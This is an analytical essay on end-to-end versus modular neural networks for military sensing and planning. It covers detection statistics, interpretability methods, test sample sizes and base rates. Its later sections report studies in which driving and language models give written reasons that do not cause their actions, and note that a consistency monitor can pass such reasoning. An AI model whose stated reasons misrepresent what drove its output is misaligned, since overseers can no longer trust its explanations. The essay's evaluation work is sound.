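The case for removing the steps is that each one passes on less information than it received. The loss is easy to calculate for a faint object, such as a small drone in an infrared video. The calculation assumes that the object's position is known and that the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve) and independent from frame to frame. A detection threshold of 3.09 standard deviations of the noise then produces a false alarm in 1 frame in 1,000. An object that adds 2.57 standard deviations to the signal crosses this threshold in 30 per cent of frames.

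Since one detection proves little, a tracker may require three detections in five frames. The probability of at least three is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

so the tracker finds the object 16 per cent of the time. Noise alone passes the same test with a probability of about 10 × 0.001³, or 1 in 100 million.

If the software adds up the raw signal over the five frames before deciding, the object's contribution grows fivefold but the noise grows only by √5, so the object stands out by 2.57 × √5 ≈ 5.74 standard deviations of the summed noise. A threshold of 5.61 standard deviations gives the same false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 million, and the object crosses it 55 per cent of the time.

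The detector lost the evidence when it turned each frame into a yes or a no. A signal of 3.0 just misses the threshold and counts the same as no signal. Even the best yes-or-no rule recovers only a little of it. With five frames and the same overall false-alarm rate, that rule uses a lower threshold, requires four detections out of five, and finds the object about 24 per cent of the time.

Both assumptions matter. If the object may have followed any of 1,000 paths, the software has to test them all and use stricter thresholds to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same. Adding up the signal then finds the object about 17 per cent of the time, while requiring detections in three of the five frames finds it less than 2 per cent of the time. If the noise is not independent from frame to frame, the false-alarm calculation is wrong for both methods, because a warm rock that looks like a target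 in one frame looks like one in all five.

This is a strong argument against yes-or-no hand-offs but a weaker one for end-to-end learning, because engineers can keep the tracker and have the detector pass on the signal strength in every frame, a method radar engineers call track-before-detect. An end-to-end network may learn to do the same if its training data include faint objects that change the correct output. When either system detects an object by summing the signal across frames, the operator may not be able to see the object in any single frame. Three separate detections in five frames would have given the operator three boxes to look at.

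Driving research supports the argument in a general way. *UniTeD* (2026) reports that a network that learned perception and planning together planned better than a set-up that kept them separate, and attributes this to losing less information and accumulating less error. Removing the steps also saves work, because nobody has to label every vehicle and kerb in the training data. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) describes a network, UAD, that needed no three-dimensional labels made by hand. Its planned paths led to a collision within three seconds in 0.43 per cent of cases, compared with 0.71 per cent for UniAD. It also ran 3.4 times as fast as UniAD.

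### What separate steps are worth

When a modular pipeline produces a bad plan, the staff can work backwards to the first wrong result, correct the part that produced it and test that part alone. MonoRace, for example, measured how far a crash had shifted the drone's camera by comparing the gates in its images with the gates predicted from the drone's estimated position. In an end-to-end network, correcting the output for one kind of vehicle requires further training of shared weights, which can change the output for other vehicles, so the whole system needs testing again.

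The best-known argument for separate steps concerns how much data training needs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) made it in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. Both worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems that had a commercial interest in the answer. They first consider how much data it takes to test a finished system. If the highest acceptable failure rate is ε, a system that fails twice as often shows its first failure after 1/(2ε) situations on average, so a much shorter test can't tell it from an acceptable one. If ε is one in a billion, that average is 500 million situations. They expect training to take several orders of magnitude more.

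They then break one kind of failure into events that have to coincide. A car hits another vehicle if the vehicle is in a dangerous position (z₂) and the detector misses it (z₁):

P(failure) = P(z₂) · P(z₁ | z₂)

If the detector misses dangerous vehicles no more often than others, this is at most P(z₂) · P(z₁), and engineers can measure both rates on ordinary traffic. More generally, if T events must coincide and earlier ones raise the probability of each by no more than a factor c,

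P(failure) ≤ cᵀ · P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_T)

With three events at one in a million each and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By their formula, roughly 16 million examples in which none of the three events occurs would support this bound at 95 per cent confidence. A test of the whole system would need about 10¹⁸ examples.

The algebra is correct, but the result depends on its assumptions, all of which are harder to justify in war. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua justify the first by pointing out that dangerous cars are close and therefore easy to see, but a dangerous military vehicle is often the one its crew has hidden most carefully.

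The assumption that sensors fail independently can just as easily be wrong. If a camera and a radar each miss one vehicle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same vehicle once in a million. But suppose one vehicle in 1,000 stands under a net that can hide it from both sensors, and each sensor independently misses half of those vehicles. Both then miss the same vehicle about once in 4,000, which is 250 times as often. The vehicles under nets account for only half of each sensor's misses, so its overall miss rate can still be one in 1,000 and gives little sign of the problem.

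The bound for the complete system also includes a term for failures that happen even when every part works. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that this term is close to zero and give a burst tyre as an example. For a military plan it may be the largest term, since a staff can detect, track and identify every vehicle correctly and still choose a bad plan. Their argument is therefore stronger for perception than for judgement. The argument also depends on backups that fail separately, but an end-to-end network can have these too, such as a radar that stops the vehicle whatever the network's output.

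Later theory shows that seeing intermediate results during training can reduce the number of examples a system needs, but doesn't always. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) studies a system that generates text by applying the same function T times, one token after another. If the learner sees all the intermediate tokens in training, the number of examples it needs doesn't grow with T. If it sees only the last token, the number can grow at almost any rate from not at all to in proportion to T, depending on the family of functions, so in the worst case a chain ten times as long needs about ten times as many examples.

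*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case at the opposite extreme. Learning a single step can take arbitrarily many examples, but the answer after two steps is always the same, so learning the end result takes none. Similarly, if a convoy should wait whatever the approaching vehicle is, a network can learn the right plan without learning to identify vehicles. These results are about text generation, and a military pipeline applies a different function at each step. They therefore show what is possible but don't predict how much data a given system needs.

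### Training many parts at once

Even with plenty of data, joint training can fail. In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) tested this with a trivial module that receives one of ten numbers, passes it through four neurons and has to output the same number. A single module has 94 weights and is easy to train. When Glasmachers stacked several and trained them together, each additional module multiplied the training effort by about ten. With five modules, eight of ten runs reached the limit of a billion gradient calculations without success.

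The extra modules also disrupted the training of a part that worked without them. A standard network for reading handwritten digits got about 99.3 per cent right by itself. With two of the trivial modules on top, only three of ten runs learned to recognise all ten digits, and with four modules training failed completely. The gradient reaches the first layers through all the later ones, so while the later ones are still random, the first layers get no useful correction.

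His last experiment resembles a military planner more closely. A simulated robot had to choose five moves in advance on a small board, using a world model that it learned at the same time. There are only 1,024 possible sequences of moves, and 25 of them reach the goal. Joint training succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot learned to turn on the spot, which avoided penalties. Each part learned without trouble when Glasmachers trained it alone, and training the world model first and then the planner solved the problem.

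Glasmachers calls his examples "somewhat contrived" and leaves open whether real systems would run into these limits. The limits haven't prevented joint training, since far larger networks now learn that way. But developers often follow his advice on the order of training. UniAD's designers trained the tracking and mapping parts first, then the whole network. According to the slides for OpenDriveLab's *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, stable perception makes the joint stage converge faster.

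### What driving research has found

UniAD was an attempt to gain the benefits of joint training while keeping the intermediate steps readable. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes an earlier attempt, a planner from Uber that learned from labelled objects, their later movements and human driving all at once. In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) rejected going directly from images to a planned path as inadequate for safety guarantees and interpretability, above all in busy cities. UniAD therefore keeps readable steps, including a forecast of which patches of ground will be occupied. Ordinary code then shifts the planned path away from those patches, so the forecast directly affects where the car goes, and a reviewer can inspect it.

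The tracks are less closely tied to the plan, because the planner also draws on the network's internal bird's-eye view of the scene, which contains more than the tracks do. According to CVPR, the conference that gave the paper its best-paper award, UniAD can produce a reasonable plan even when its own detection step has missed a critical vehicle. This is the advantage of the faint-object example in practice, since evidence too weak for a box still reached the planner. But it also makes an accident investigator's work harder, because the car may brake for something that never appeared on the display.

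A jointly trained network can also lose evidence when one part passes its results to another. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces a weakness of UniAD to its planner, which compresses the whole scene into a single query (a list of numbers). The paper's method scores possible speeds by several criteria. In closed-loop tests, in which the network controls the car, this method reached a driving score of 40.50 with UniAD's planner, below the original system's 45.12, but 59.44 when each criterion had its own query.

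Yin, Kan and Watzenig (2025) write in *MAP* that developers rarely check whether the intermediate results of end-to-end models are correct, and that it is often unclear how the map influences the final path. They fed the map features directly to the planner. In a competition on recorded drives, the share of planned paths that left the road fell from 0.89 to 0.39 per cent, but the collision rate rose from 0.71 to 0.96 per cent. They also cite research in which planners that used only the car's own past motion did about as well as others. A good score on recorded drives therefore doesn't prove that a planner uses its cameras, let alone its intermediate results.

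*Perception in Plan* (2025), a different successor, makes perception depend on the plan. Its network examines the scene point by point along the path it is considering, and it scored worse without this guidance. This suits a car, which can only hit what lies in its way. In a weapon, the same design could devote the least processing to people standing to one side of the target.

In the most direct comparison, *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (October 2026), Zhang, Tian and colleagues trained planners with and without perception labels. These labels are extra training signals that make a network output a readable map and the positions of other road users. In some runs they added a "teacher", a large vision network whose internal representations the planner learned to match. The scores combine collisions, rule-keeping, progress and comfort,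 and human drivers score 97.9.

| Planner | With perception labels | Without |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, no teacher | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| TransFuser, least helpful of five teachers | 88.8 | 86.4 |
| TransFuser, most helpful teacher | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| DiffusionDrive, with a teacher | 91.3 to 91.9 | 92.3 |

The planner without readable steps scored 92.3, the highest in the comparison with other recent systems. But the planner that kept those steps scored within about a point of it, and TransFuser did slightly better with labels in every row. Labels also protected TransFuser against a poor choice of teacher. On this evidence, a buyer who insists on readable steps gives up very little performance.

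The scores come from a simulation in which other cars don't react, and a different test can reverse the ranking. Rap*, a planner without perception labels, beat DiffusionDrive 49.2 to 35.8 on a harder set of scenes, both with a teacher. It lost 10.3 to 28.6 in a simulator where other cars do react. The two planners also choose their paths by different methods, so the labels may not explain the results.

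The planner that scored 92.3 learned to see partly from a teacher model already trained on a very large collection of images, not from driving decisions alone. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a trained teacher with a random one, scores fell below those of planners with no teacher. A developer working with radar returns or radio signals would need a teacher trained on that kind of data, but has far less of it than developers of vision networks have photographs.

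## Getting readable information back out of the network

Engineers can try to recover some of the information that a network no longer outputs. They can mark the parts of an image that affected the output, train an extra output that translates the network's internal numbers, make the network compute its decision from a list of named concepts, or have it generate a written explanation. All of these methods give readable results, but a commander also needs the explanation to be faithful and possible to act on. A faithful explanation identifies what in fact produced the output.

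Suppose the network in the road example recommends holding the convoy, and its explanation points to the approaching vehicle. An engineer can check this plausible explanation by editing the vehicle out of the video and running the network again. If the recommendation doesn't change, the vehicle probably wasn't the reason, unless something else in the scene was enough by itself to produce the same recommendation.

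A usable explanation also has to arrive before the decision and refer to something the staff can verify. Svenmarck and colleagues draw on research into how people explain things to each other. People usually want to know why a system recommended one option rather than a specific alternative, and they expect one or two causes, not all of them. A commander might ask why the convoy should wait instead of taking another route. "The vehicle will reach the bridge first" is easier to use as an answer than a coloured patch on an image, because another sensor can confirm it.

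### Heatmaps

A heatmap colours an image by how much each part mattered to one output, such as the score for "military". The simplest kind uses the gradient. The software keeps the weights fixed and calculates how much the score S would change if each pixel x became slightly brighter:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

The gradient measures the score's sensitivity to a pixel, which can differ from the pixel's contribution. Suppose a score rises in step with a pixel's brightness up to 1 and stays flat after that. At a brightness of 3 the gradient is zero, although the pixel has raised the score from 0 to 1. The integrated gradients method corrects this by averaging the gradient over every stage between a blank image and the real one, then multiplying the average by the pixel's brightness. Here that gives 1/3 × 3 = 1, the full contribution. Another method, Grad-CAM, takes the gradient at a late layer of the network,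 where each number describes a whole patch of the image, so its maps are coarser.

*RISE* (2018) describes a method that needs no access to the network's internals. The software hides random parts of the image, runs the network, notes the score and repeats this many times. The importance of a pixel is the average score over all the runs in which that pixel stayed visible:

importance = E[ f(image ⊙ M) | M(pixel) = 1 ]

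Here f is the network's score and M is the random mask. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used 4,000 masks per image. SkyDreamer's policy takes 1.3 milliseconds per decision, so running it 4,000 times in a row would take over five seconds. That is longer than the drone needs for a lap of its small tracks, but an analyst studying a ship at a distance can wait that long.

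### The harpoon

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, a white paper by the sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a fictional scenario in which a submarine scans the surface with a camera on its mast. Software labels two of three vessels as civilian but can't classify the third. The researchers also ran a real classifier on a photograph of a whaling ship that they had picked for the purpose. It gave 28 per cent to "training ship" and 20 per cent to "patrol boat". They count "training ship" as a rather civilian class, although navies have training ships too.

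They then made a RISE heatmap for each label. The map for the military label highlighted the harpoon at the bow, and the map for the civilian label highlighted the rigging. In the scenario, the officer zooms in on the bow, recognises the harpoon and concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat. The submarine dives to avoid a collision.

The heatmap is useful because it shows the officer where to look, but it does not identify the object as a harpoon. If the officer had taken the harpoon for a gun, the same map would have seemed to confirm the military label. The example also depends on the classifier producing a separate score for each type of ship, so that there is a "military" score to explain. An end-to-end system might not have this intermediate result. For a network that goes directly from the camera image to "dive", a heatmap could highlight the ship's bow, but the officer would not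 learn whether the network had responded to a weapon or to a ship on a collision course.

The white paper concludes that the harpoon raised the military score, but its account of the example includes no direct test of this. One such test would be to paint the harpoon out of the photograph and see whether the score for "patrol boat" falls below 20 per cent. The researchers would also need to paint out an equally conspicuous part of the ship for comparison, because any edit can change the score.

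### Heatmaps that ignore the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) showed the need for such tests. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a saliency map (a heatmap) that explains its decisions ought to change. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but those from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed the same.

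In another test, the team shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95 per cent of them. On new images it could only guess. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no training. With integrated gradients, the signs of the values became scrambled, but the outline of a bird remained visible even after the team had randomised several blocks of layers. An analyst could easily have accepted that map.

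Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that some of these failures may come from the images used in the tests. If each picture contains one object in front of a plain background, the object is the only thing a map could highlight. They built tasks with several objects or partial objects, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that Guided Backpropagation passed this version. The objection weakens the evidence against particular methods, but it doesn't show that their maps are faithful, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong thing.

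A newer experiment avoids part of this problem by controlling which features are useful for the network's task. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark partly covered 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures, so it was a useful clue. In another version, it appeared on half of the dog pictures and half of the cat pictures, and in a third it was absent.

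The networks trained on the first version did use the watermark as a clue. Given one dog picture and one cat picture, they ranked the two correctly 92 per cent of the time, but only 79 per cent once the watermark was equally common on both. A faithful heatmap should therefore highlight the watermark much more for these networks than for the others. But the five methods tested, including integrated gradients, highlighted it for all the networks, even those that had never seen a watermark in training. The watermark's presence in the picture explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in how strongly the maps marked that area, while whether it had been a clue in training explained at most 3 per cent.

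This is strong evidence against using those five methods to find out what a network has learned. It doesn't settle the harpoon case, because RISE and Grad-CAM were not among the five. The two ship maps also highlighted different parts of the same photograph, so they can't both have simply followed the most conspicuous edges. Heatmaps have also exposed real faults. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) cites a study in which Grad-CAM showed that a 97.6 per cent accurate radar classifier relied on the background for six of ten vehicle types.

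Researchers can test a heatmap by hiding the parts of the input it marks as important and measuring how far the score drops, or by keeping only those parts and measuring how much of the score remains. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists these among several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), the results also depend on the size of the hidden pieces and what replaces them. For example, the network may never have seen a grey square over a ship's bow, so the square itself may affect the score. When other researchers removed the highlighted pixels and retrained the network, several heatmap methods did little better than a random ranking of pixels.

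Systems that act over time are even harder to interpret. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) points out that a reinforcement-learning agent's actions can affect one another over long periods, while a heatmap covers a single moment. If a drone turns left because of something it saw ten seconds ago, the current image may contain nothing for the heatmap to highlight.

### Decoders

SkyDreamer uses a different approach. It has a decoder that translates the network's hidden state, a long list of numbers carried from one decision to the next, into running estimates of its own position, speed and camera angle that a person can read.

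The read-outs were accurate when Verraest and colleagues compared them with the true values for 20 simulated drones with different physical properties. The typical error was 10 to 15 centimetres in position, half a metre per second in speed and about one degree in camera angle. These figures include only drones that completed their flights, so they don't measure the decoder's accuracy just before a crash. The decoder could not estimate some properties, such as drag, at all. It also helps engineers correct the network, because they can run a recorded flight through a corrected version and check whether an error in position has disappeared, without flying again.

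Like the boxes on UniAD's display, an accurate read-out is evidence of what information the network had, not of what it used, because SkyDreamer's policy works from the hidden state itself. Suppose the hidden state contains two numbers, h₁ and h₂, which both follow the drone's distance from a wall. The decoder reads h₁ and the policy reads h₂:

read-out = h₁  action = k · h₂

While h₁ and h₂ are both 3, the display correctly shows three metres and the drone flies well. If bad light raises h₂ to 5 but leaves h₁ at 3, the display still shows three metres while the drone flies as if it had five. The operator could not have predicted this from the decoder's past accuracy.

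To find out whether the action depends on the read-out, an engineer has to change the internal value and watch the action. In this example, setting h₁ to 4 moves the display by a metre but doesn't change the motor commands, so the action doesn't depend on the read-out. Real hidden states have hundreds of numbers or more, and many different changes would shift the read-out by one metre. The engineer therefore needs to compare the chosen change with a random change of the same size, which should have less effect, and with a simulated drone that really is a metre further from the wall. If the altered network reacts as that drone's network does, the read-out probably reflects something the policy uses. If it reacts differently, the change may have produced a hidden state that never occurs in flight.

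Some of SkyDreamer's results show that a drone can fly well even when the values decoded from its network are inaccurate. In some training runs, the estimates of the drone's physical properties were poor or drifted over time, yet the drone flew about as well. Either the policy didn't depend on those values, or it encoded them in a form the decoder couldn't read. Flight does depend on the estimated position relative to the next gate, because the code that updates the list of gates uses it.

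A commander can act on a position in metres, since another sensor can confirm it. A decoder that reports whether an object is hostile would be more valuable but much harder to train, because someone has to correctly label thousands of real examples.

### Concept bottlenecks

The gap between read-out and action disappears if the action has to pass through the read-out. This is the idea of the concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced under that name in 2020. One part of the network, g, turns the image x into scores for concepts that people have chosen. Another part, f, sees only those scores:

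c = g(x), a = f(c)

For the vehicle on the road, the concepts might be "tracked vehicle", "mounted weapon", "carrying passengers" and "heading for the bridge". If an officer sees that the network has wrongly marked the vehicle as armed, they can correct the score, and f calculates a new recommendation from the corrected list. Neither a heatmap nor SkyDreamer's decoder allows this. The staff can also see why the system recommended one plan over another by finding out which concept would have to change to reverse the choice.

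A bottleneck's effect on accuracy depends on the task. When Koh and colleagues trained networks to recognise 200 species of bird, an ordinary network got about 17 per cent wrong. The bottleneck version got about 20 per cent wrong when they trained both parts together and 24 per cent when they trained them separately. In grading arthritis from knee X-rays, where doctors had already defined the relevant signs, the bottleneck versions did slightly better than the ordinary network. Bottlenecks also require someone to label the concepts in the training images. A bottleneck for military planning would need a long list of concepts covering positions, identities, routes and civilians, which would make it very similar to the modular pipeline.

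Information can also leak past the named concepts. Ten yes-or-no answers carry at most 10 bits, while ten scores from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01 can carry up to 67. Suppose g gives "mounted weapon" a score of 0.91 for armed vehicles in a desert and 0.94 for armed vehicles in a town. An officer reads both as "yes", but f can learn to treat them differently, so that the recommendation depends on terrain even though terrain is not one of the named concepts. When g and f are trained together, the gradient reinforces such a code if it improves the final output. Rounding the scores to yes or no prevents most of this leakage, but also removes information about uncertainty. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 and found that the natural remedies did not fully prevent it.

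### Written reasons

Vision-language-action models can write a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian" before they output a path. A commander can read this at once and compare it with the scene. But the path usually depends on the camera images as well as the sentence, so the sentence is not a bottleneck that all the information must pass through.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. Under its strict definition of the second kind, if an engineer overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the model must not be able to recover the original plan directly from the images. The researchers also tested a driving model on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the model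 often predicted the human driver's path better even where its written reasons were no better or had become worse.

A study from October 2026 carried out the overwriting test on finished models. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, took four driving models and kept the camera images fixed while they edited the reasons the models had written. In some runs they deleted the text. In others, a language model rewrote the decision to give a different one, for example "nudge left" in place of "nudge right". Since a model may react to any new wording, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

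effect of an edit = shift in path after the edit − shift in path after the paraphrase

For comparison, they blanked out the cameras and measured how far the path moved. The table gives the average shift in metres and the share of scenes in which the unedited path ended on the side the model had named.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Path matched stated left or right |
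|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Under 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 |

(ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes.) Replacing the decision in AutoVLA's text moved its path less than deleting the text did, even though the path matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 cases on a second set of scenes. The most likely explanation is that the text and the path both follow from the same images and instructions, so they agree without one causing the other.

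Alpamayo-1.5 has the opposite problem. Rewriting its decision moved the path only a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did, and its own statements of "left" or "right" predicted the path no better than chance. That comparison may somewhat understate how well the statements match the path. The paper's examples include small nudges around a parked truck or a barricade, and on a bending road the side on which a path ends depends more on the bend than on the nudge.

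Manalu and colleagues also used software to remove objects given as reasons in the models' output and fill in the background. The new reasons no longer mentioned the missing object, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new text.

Other tests rank the models similarly but are more favourable to one of them. *VLADriveBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that also edits the stated reasons. According to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), it found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning does shape its actions, while ORION's has no causal role. The benchmark compared words and actions only for speeding up and slowing down, so a model could do well on it even if its words often didn't match whether it went left or right. *Drive the Thoughts* cites another experiment, in which Alpamayo-R1's path shifted 5.3 times as much when disturbed sensor data changed its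 written reasons as when the reasons stayed the same. A change in the text is therefore a useful warning sign, but the disturbance could have altered the text and the path independently.

*Drive the Thoughts* proposes a monitor that compares the model's stated reasons with its path while the car is driving. Such a monitor could catch a model that outputs "left" and goes right. But it would pass nearly all of AutoVLA's decisions, because it checks whether the reasons match the path, not whether they caused it. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their consistency score, which they used as a training reward. A high score is necessary for faithful reasoning but doesn't prove it.

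Training a model to reason first doesn't guarantee that it uses the reasoning. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) trained one stage to write reasons and a later stage to plan from them. The plans still became much worse when the researchers removed other text that accompanied the images, so the planner had been relying on that text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that driving benchmarks usually score the behaviour without testing whether the reasoning is faithful to it, so developers may not notice the problem.

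The evidence on language models, which armies are trying out as planners, is somewhat better. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews work in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that comparison used only one kind of planted hint. Faithfulness also varied with the model and the task. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for failures without planting hints and still found some in the reasoning models. One sign of failure is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues differently each time. A planning staff can test for this without access to the network by asking in one session whether the northern route is safer than the southern one, and in another whether the southern is safer than the northern. If the model answers yes both times, the arguments it gave did not produce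 its answer.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The largest military effort on this problem was DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built systems that explained how they classified images and video or controlled simulated vehicles. The teams tested these systems on more than 10,000 people in total. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues summarised the results in a 2021 retrospective.

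Users preferred a decision with an explanation to a decision alone. But explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations helped most when the system was wrong, especially in unusual cases. This last finding is the most relevant to a commander, who has little use for an explanation of an obviously correct decision.

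These studies measured how explanations affected people, but even an unfaithful explanation can please its readers or help them with a particular task. The programme produced a public software collection, the Explainable AI Toolkit, which includes heatmap methods. In 2022 DARPA began another programme, In the Moment, to study when people would be willing to delegate decisions that have no agreed right answer, such as whom to treat first after an attack. Tests of faithfulness have since come mostly from civilian research.

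### The methods compared

| Method | What it shows | How it misleads | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient heatmaps, including integrated gradients | Which pixels would change the score | May highlight conspicuous edges whatever the network has learned | Little computing, but access to the weights |
| RISE heatmaps | Which parts of the image change the score when hidden | The hiding can disturb the score; shows a place, not a meaning | Thousands of runs per image |
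| Decoder | What information the hidden state contains | The policy may not use that information | True values for training |
| Changing an internal value | Whether the action depends on it | The change may create a state that never occurs in use | Access to the internals and many comparison runs |
| Concept bottleneck | The named concepts behind the output | Scores can carry information that nobody named | Concept labels and, on some tasks, accuracy |
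| Written reasons | An account that anyone can read | May agree with the action without causing it, or contradict it | Time to generate the text, and editing tests to check it |

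## Testing a system whose steps cannot be checked one by one

If a network's explanations may be unfaithful, the most dependable way left to judge it is to run it many times and count its mistakes. Testers need inputs and a way to tell good outputs from bad ones, but they don't need the network's weights. The count has a precise meaning, but it is narrower than people often assume.

### How many trials it takes

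Suppose a system fails with probability p in every trial, independently of the other trials. It then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that makes this probability smaller than 5 per cent, which leaves an upper limit of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. In the HAVE HEAT tests of the X-62A, Lockheed Martin counts 27 intercepts and calls the intercepts successful, without stating outright that all 27 were. If they were, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10.5 per cent.

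| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Trials needed, with no failure | Flights at HAVE HEAT's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 10.5 per cent of the time | 27 | 8 |
| Fails less than 1 per cent of the time | 299 | 89 |
| Fails less than 0.1 per cent of the time | 2,995 | 888 |

A single failure raises the 299 to 473. Retraining the network starts the count again.

The assumption of independence favours HAVE HEAT, because the agent flew its 27 intercepts in only eight flights. If haze or a badly adjusted sensor would have spoilt every intercept on a given day, the 27 count as only about eight trials, and the upper limit rises to 31 per cent.

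When a system has failed a few times in testing, the results give a range for its true success rate. MonoRace's most reliable controller completed 38 of its 43 flights, or 88.4 per cent, which is compatible with a true rate of about 75 to 95 per cent. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the mishaps to development or hardware. Excluding three of the five failures on those grounds would raise the score to 38 out of 40, or 95 per cent. But hardware faults such as loose cables also happen in service, so testers should decide before the first flight which failures they will count.

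### When nearly everything in view is civilian

Even a well-measured error rate can mislead someone who has to act on an alarm. Suppose a recogniser is right 95 per cent of the time on military objects and 95 per cent of the time on civilian ones, and that 1 object in 100 is military. Among 10,000 objects, 100 are military and the recogniser raises the alarm for 95 of them. It also raises the alarm for 5 per cent of the 9,900 civilian objects, which is 495. Of its 590 alarms, only 95 are right:

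95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16 per cent

In a test with equal numbers of military and civilian objects, 95 per cent of the same recogniser's alarms would be right. The difference comes entirely from the mix of objects. Where 1 object in 100 is military, the recogniser would have to be right on about 99.9 per cent of civilian objects for nine in ten of its alarms to be right. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, since a program that labels everything "civilian" is 99 per cent accurate with that mix.

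A reviewer therefore needs the error rates and an estimate of how common military objects will be where the force intends to use the system. Testers can measure a recogniser's error rates by comparing its labels with what the objects actually are. An end-to-end network that returns only a plan gives them no labels to compare. They can count how often it recommends a strike on a civilian vehicle, but if it recommends holding a convoy, they can't tell whether it has taken an approaching vehicle for a military one.

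### The tanks and the weather

The best-known story about testing neural networks involves the US Army and camouflaged tanks. In the usual version, researchers took 100 photographs of woods with tanks in them and 100 of woods without. They trained a network on half of each set and tested it on the other half, and it got every picture right. The Pentagon then tried it on new photographs, and it did no better than chance. The researchers had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

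This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects versions published since 1992 and finds that they differ in almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the network tells the photos apart by the clouds, the time of day or how the film was developed. No version leads back to a first-hand report.

The essay does find two real events behind the story. In the early 1960s Laveen Kanal and a colleague, N. C. Randall, built a network that recognised tanks in aerial photographs, and Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, wrote in a 2013 email that he had attended a talk on such a network about half a century earlier. He had pointed out to the speaker that the picture with tanks was taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, and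 suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. The essay proposes that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's work and that people who repeated Fredkin's suggestion came to report it as a finding. That link is a guess, but people have retold the story for decades without a source, which is a good reason to treat it as a legend.

The fault the story describes, called a shortcut, is still possible. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with that answer. The story is also right about how a test can miss one. In the story, the researchers held back half of their photographs for testing, but those came from the same days as the other half, so the test could not expose the shortcut.

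According to the essay, modern networks seldom fail in this way. Developers usually start from a network already trained on a huge, varied collection of photographs, and they shift, flip, brighten and darken the training images so that crude clues stop working. The essay argues that if such failures were common, people would cite real ones instead of a fictional one. Research on radar images does provide some real examples.

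### Recognising vehicles without the vehicle

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images of the ground from radar echoes, by day or night and through cloud. The standard test for recognising vehicles in these images is MSTAR, a public collection from the 1990s covering ten types of military vehicle. Deep networks identify about 99 per cent of its test images correctly. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which presents a newer collection, describes MSTAR's setting as flat grass with a clean background and warns of a false correlation between background and target.

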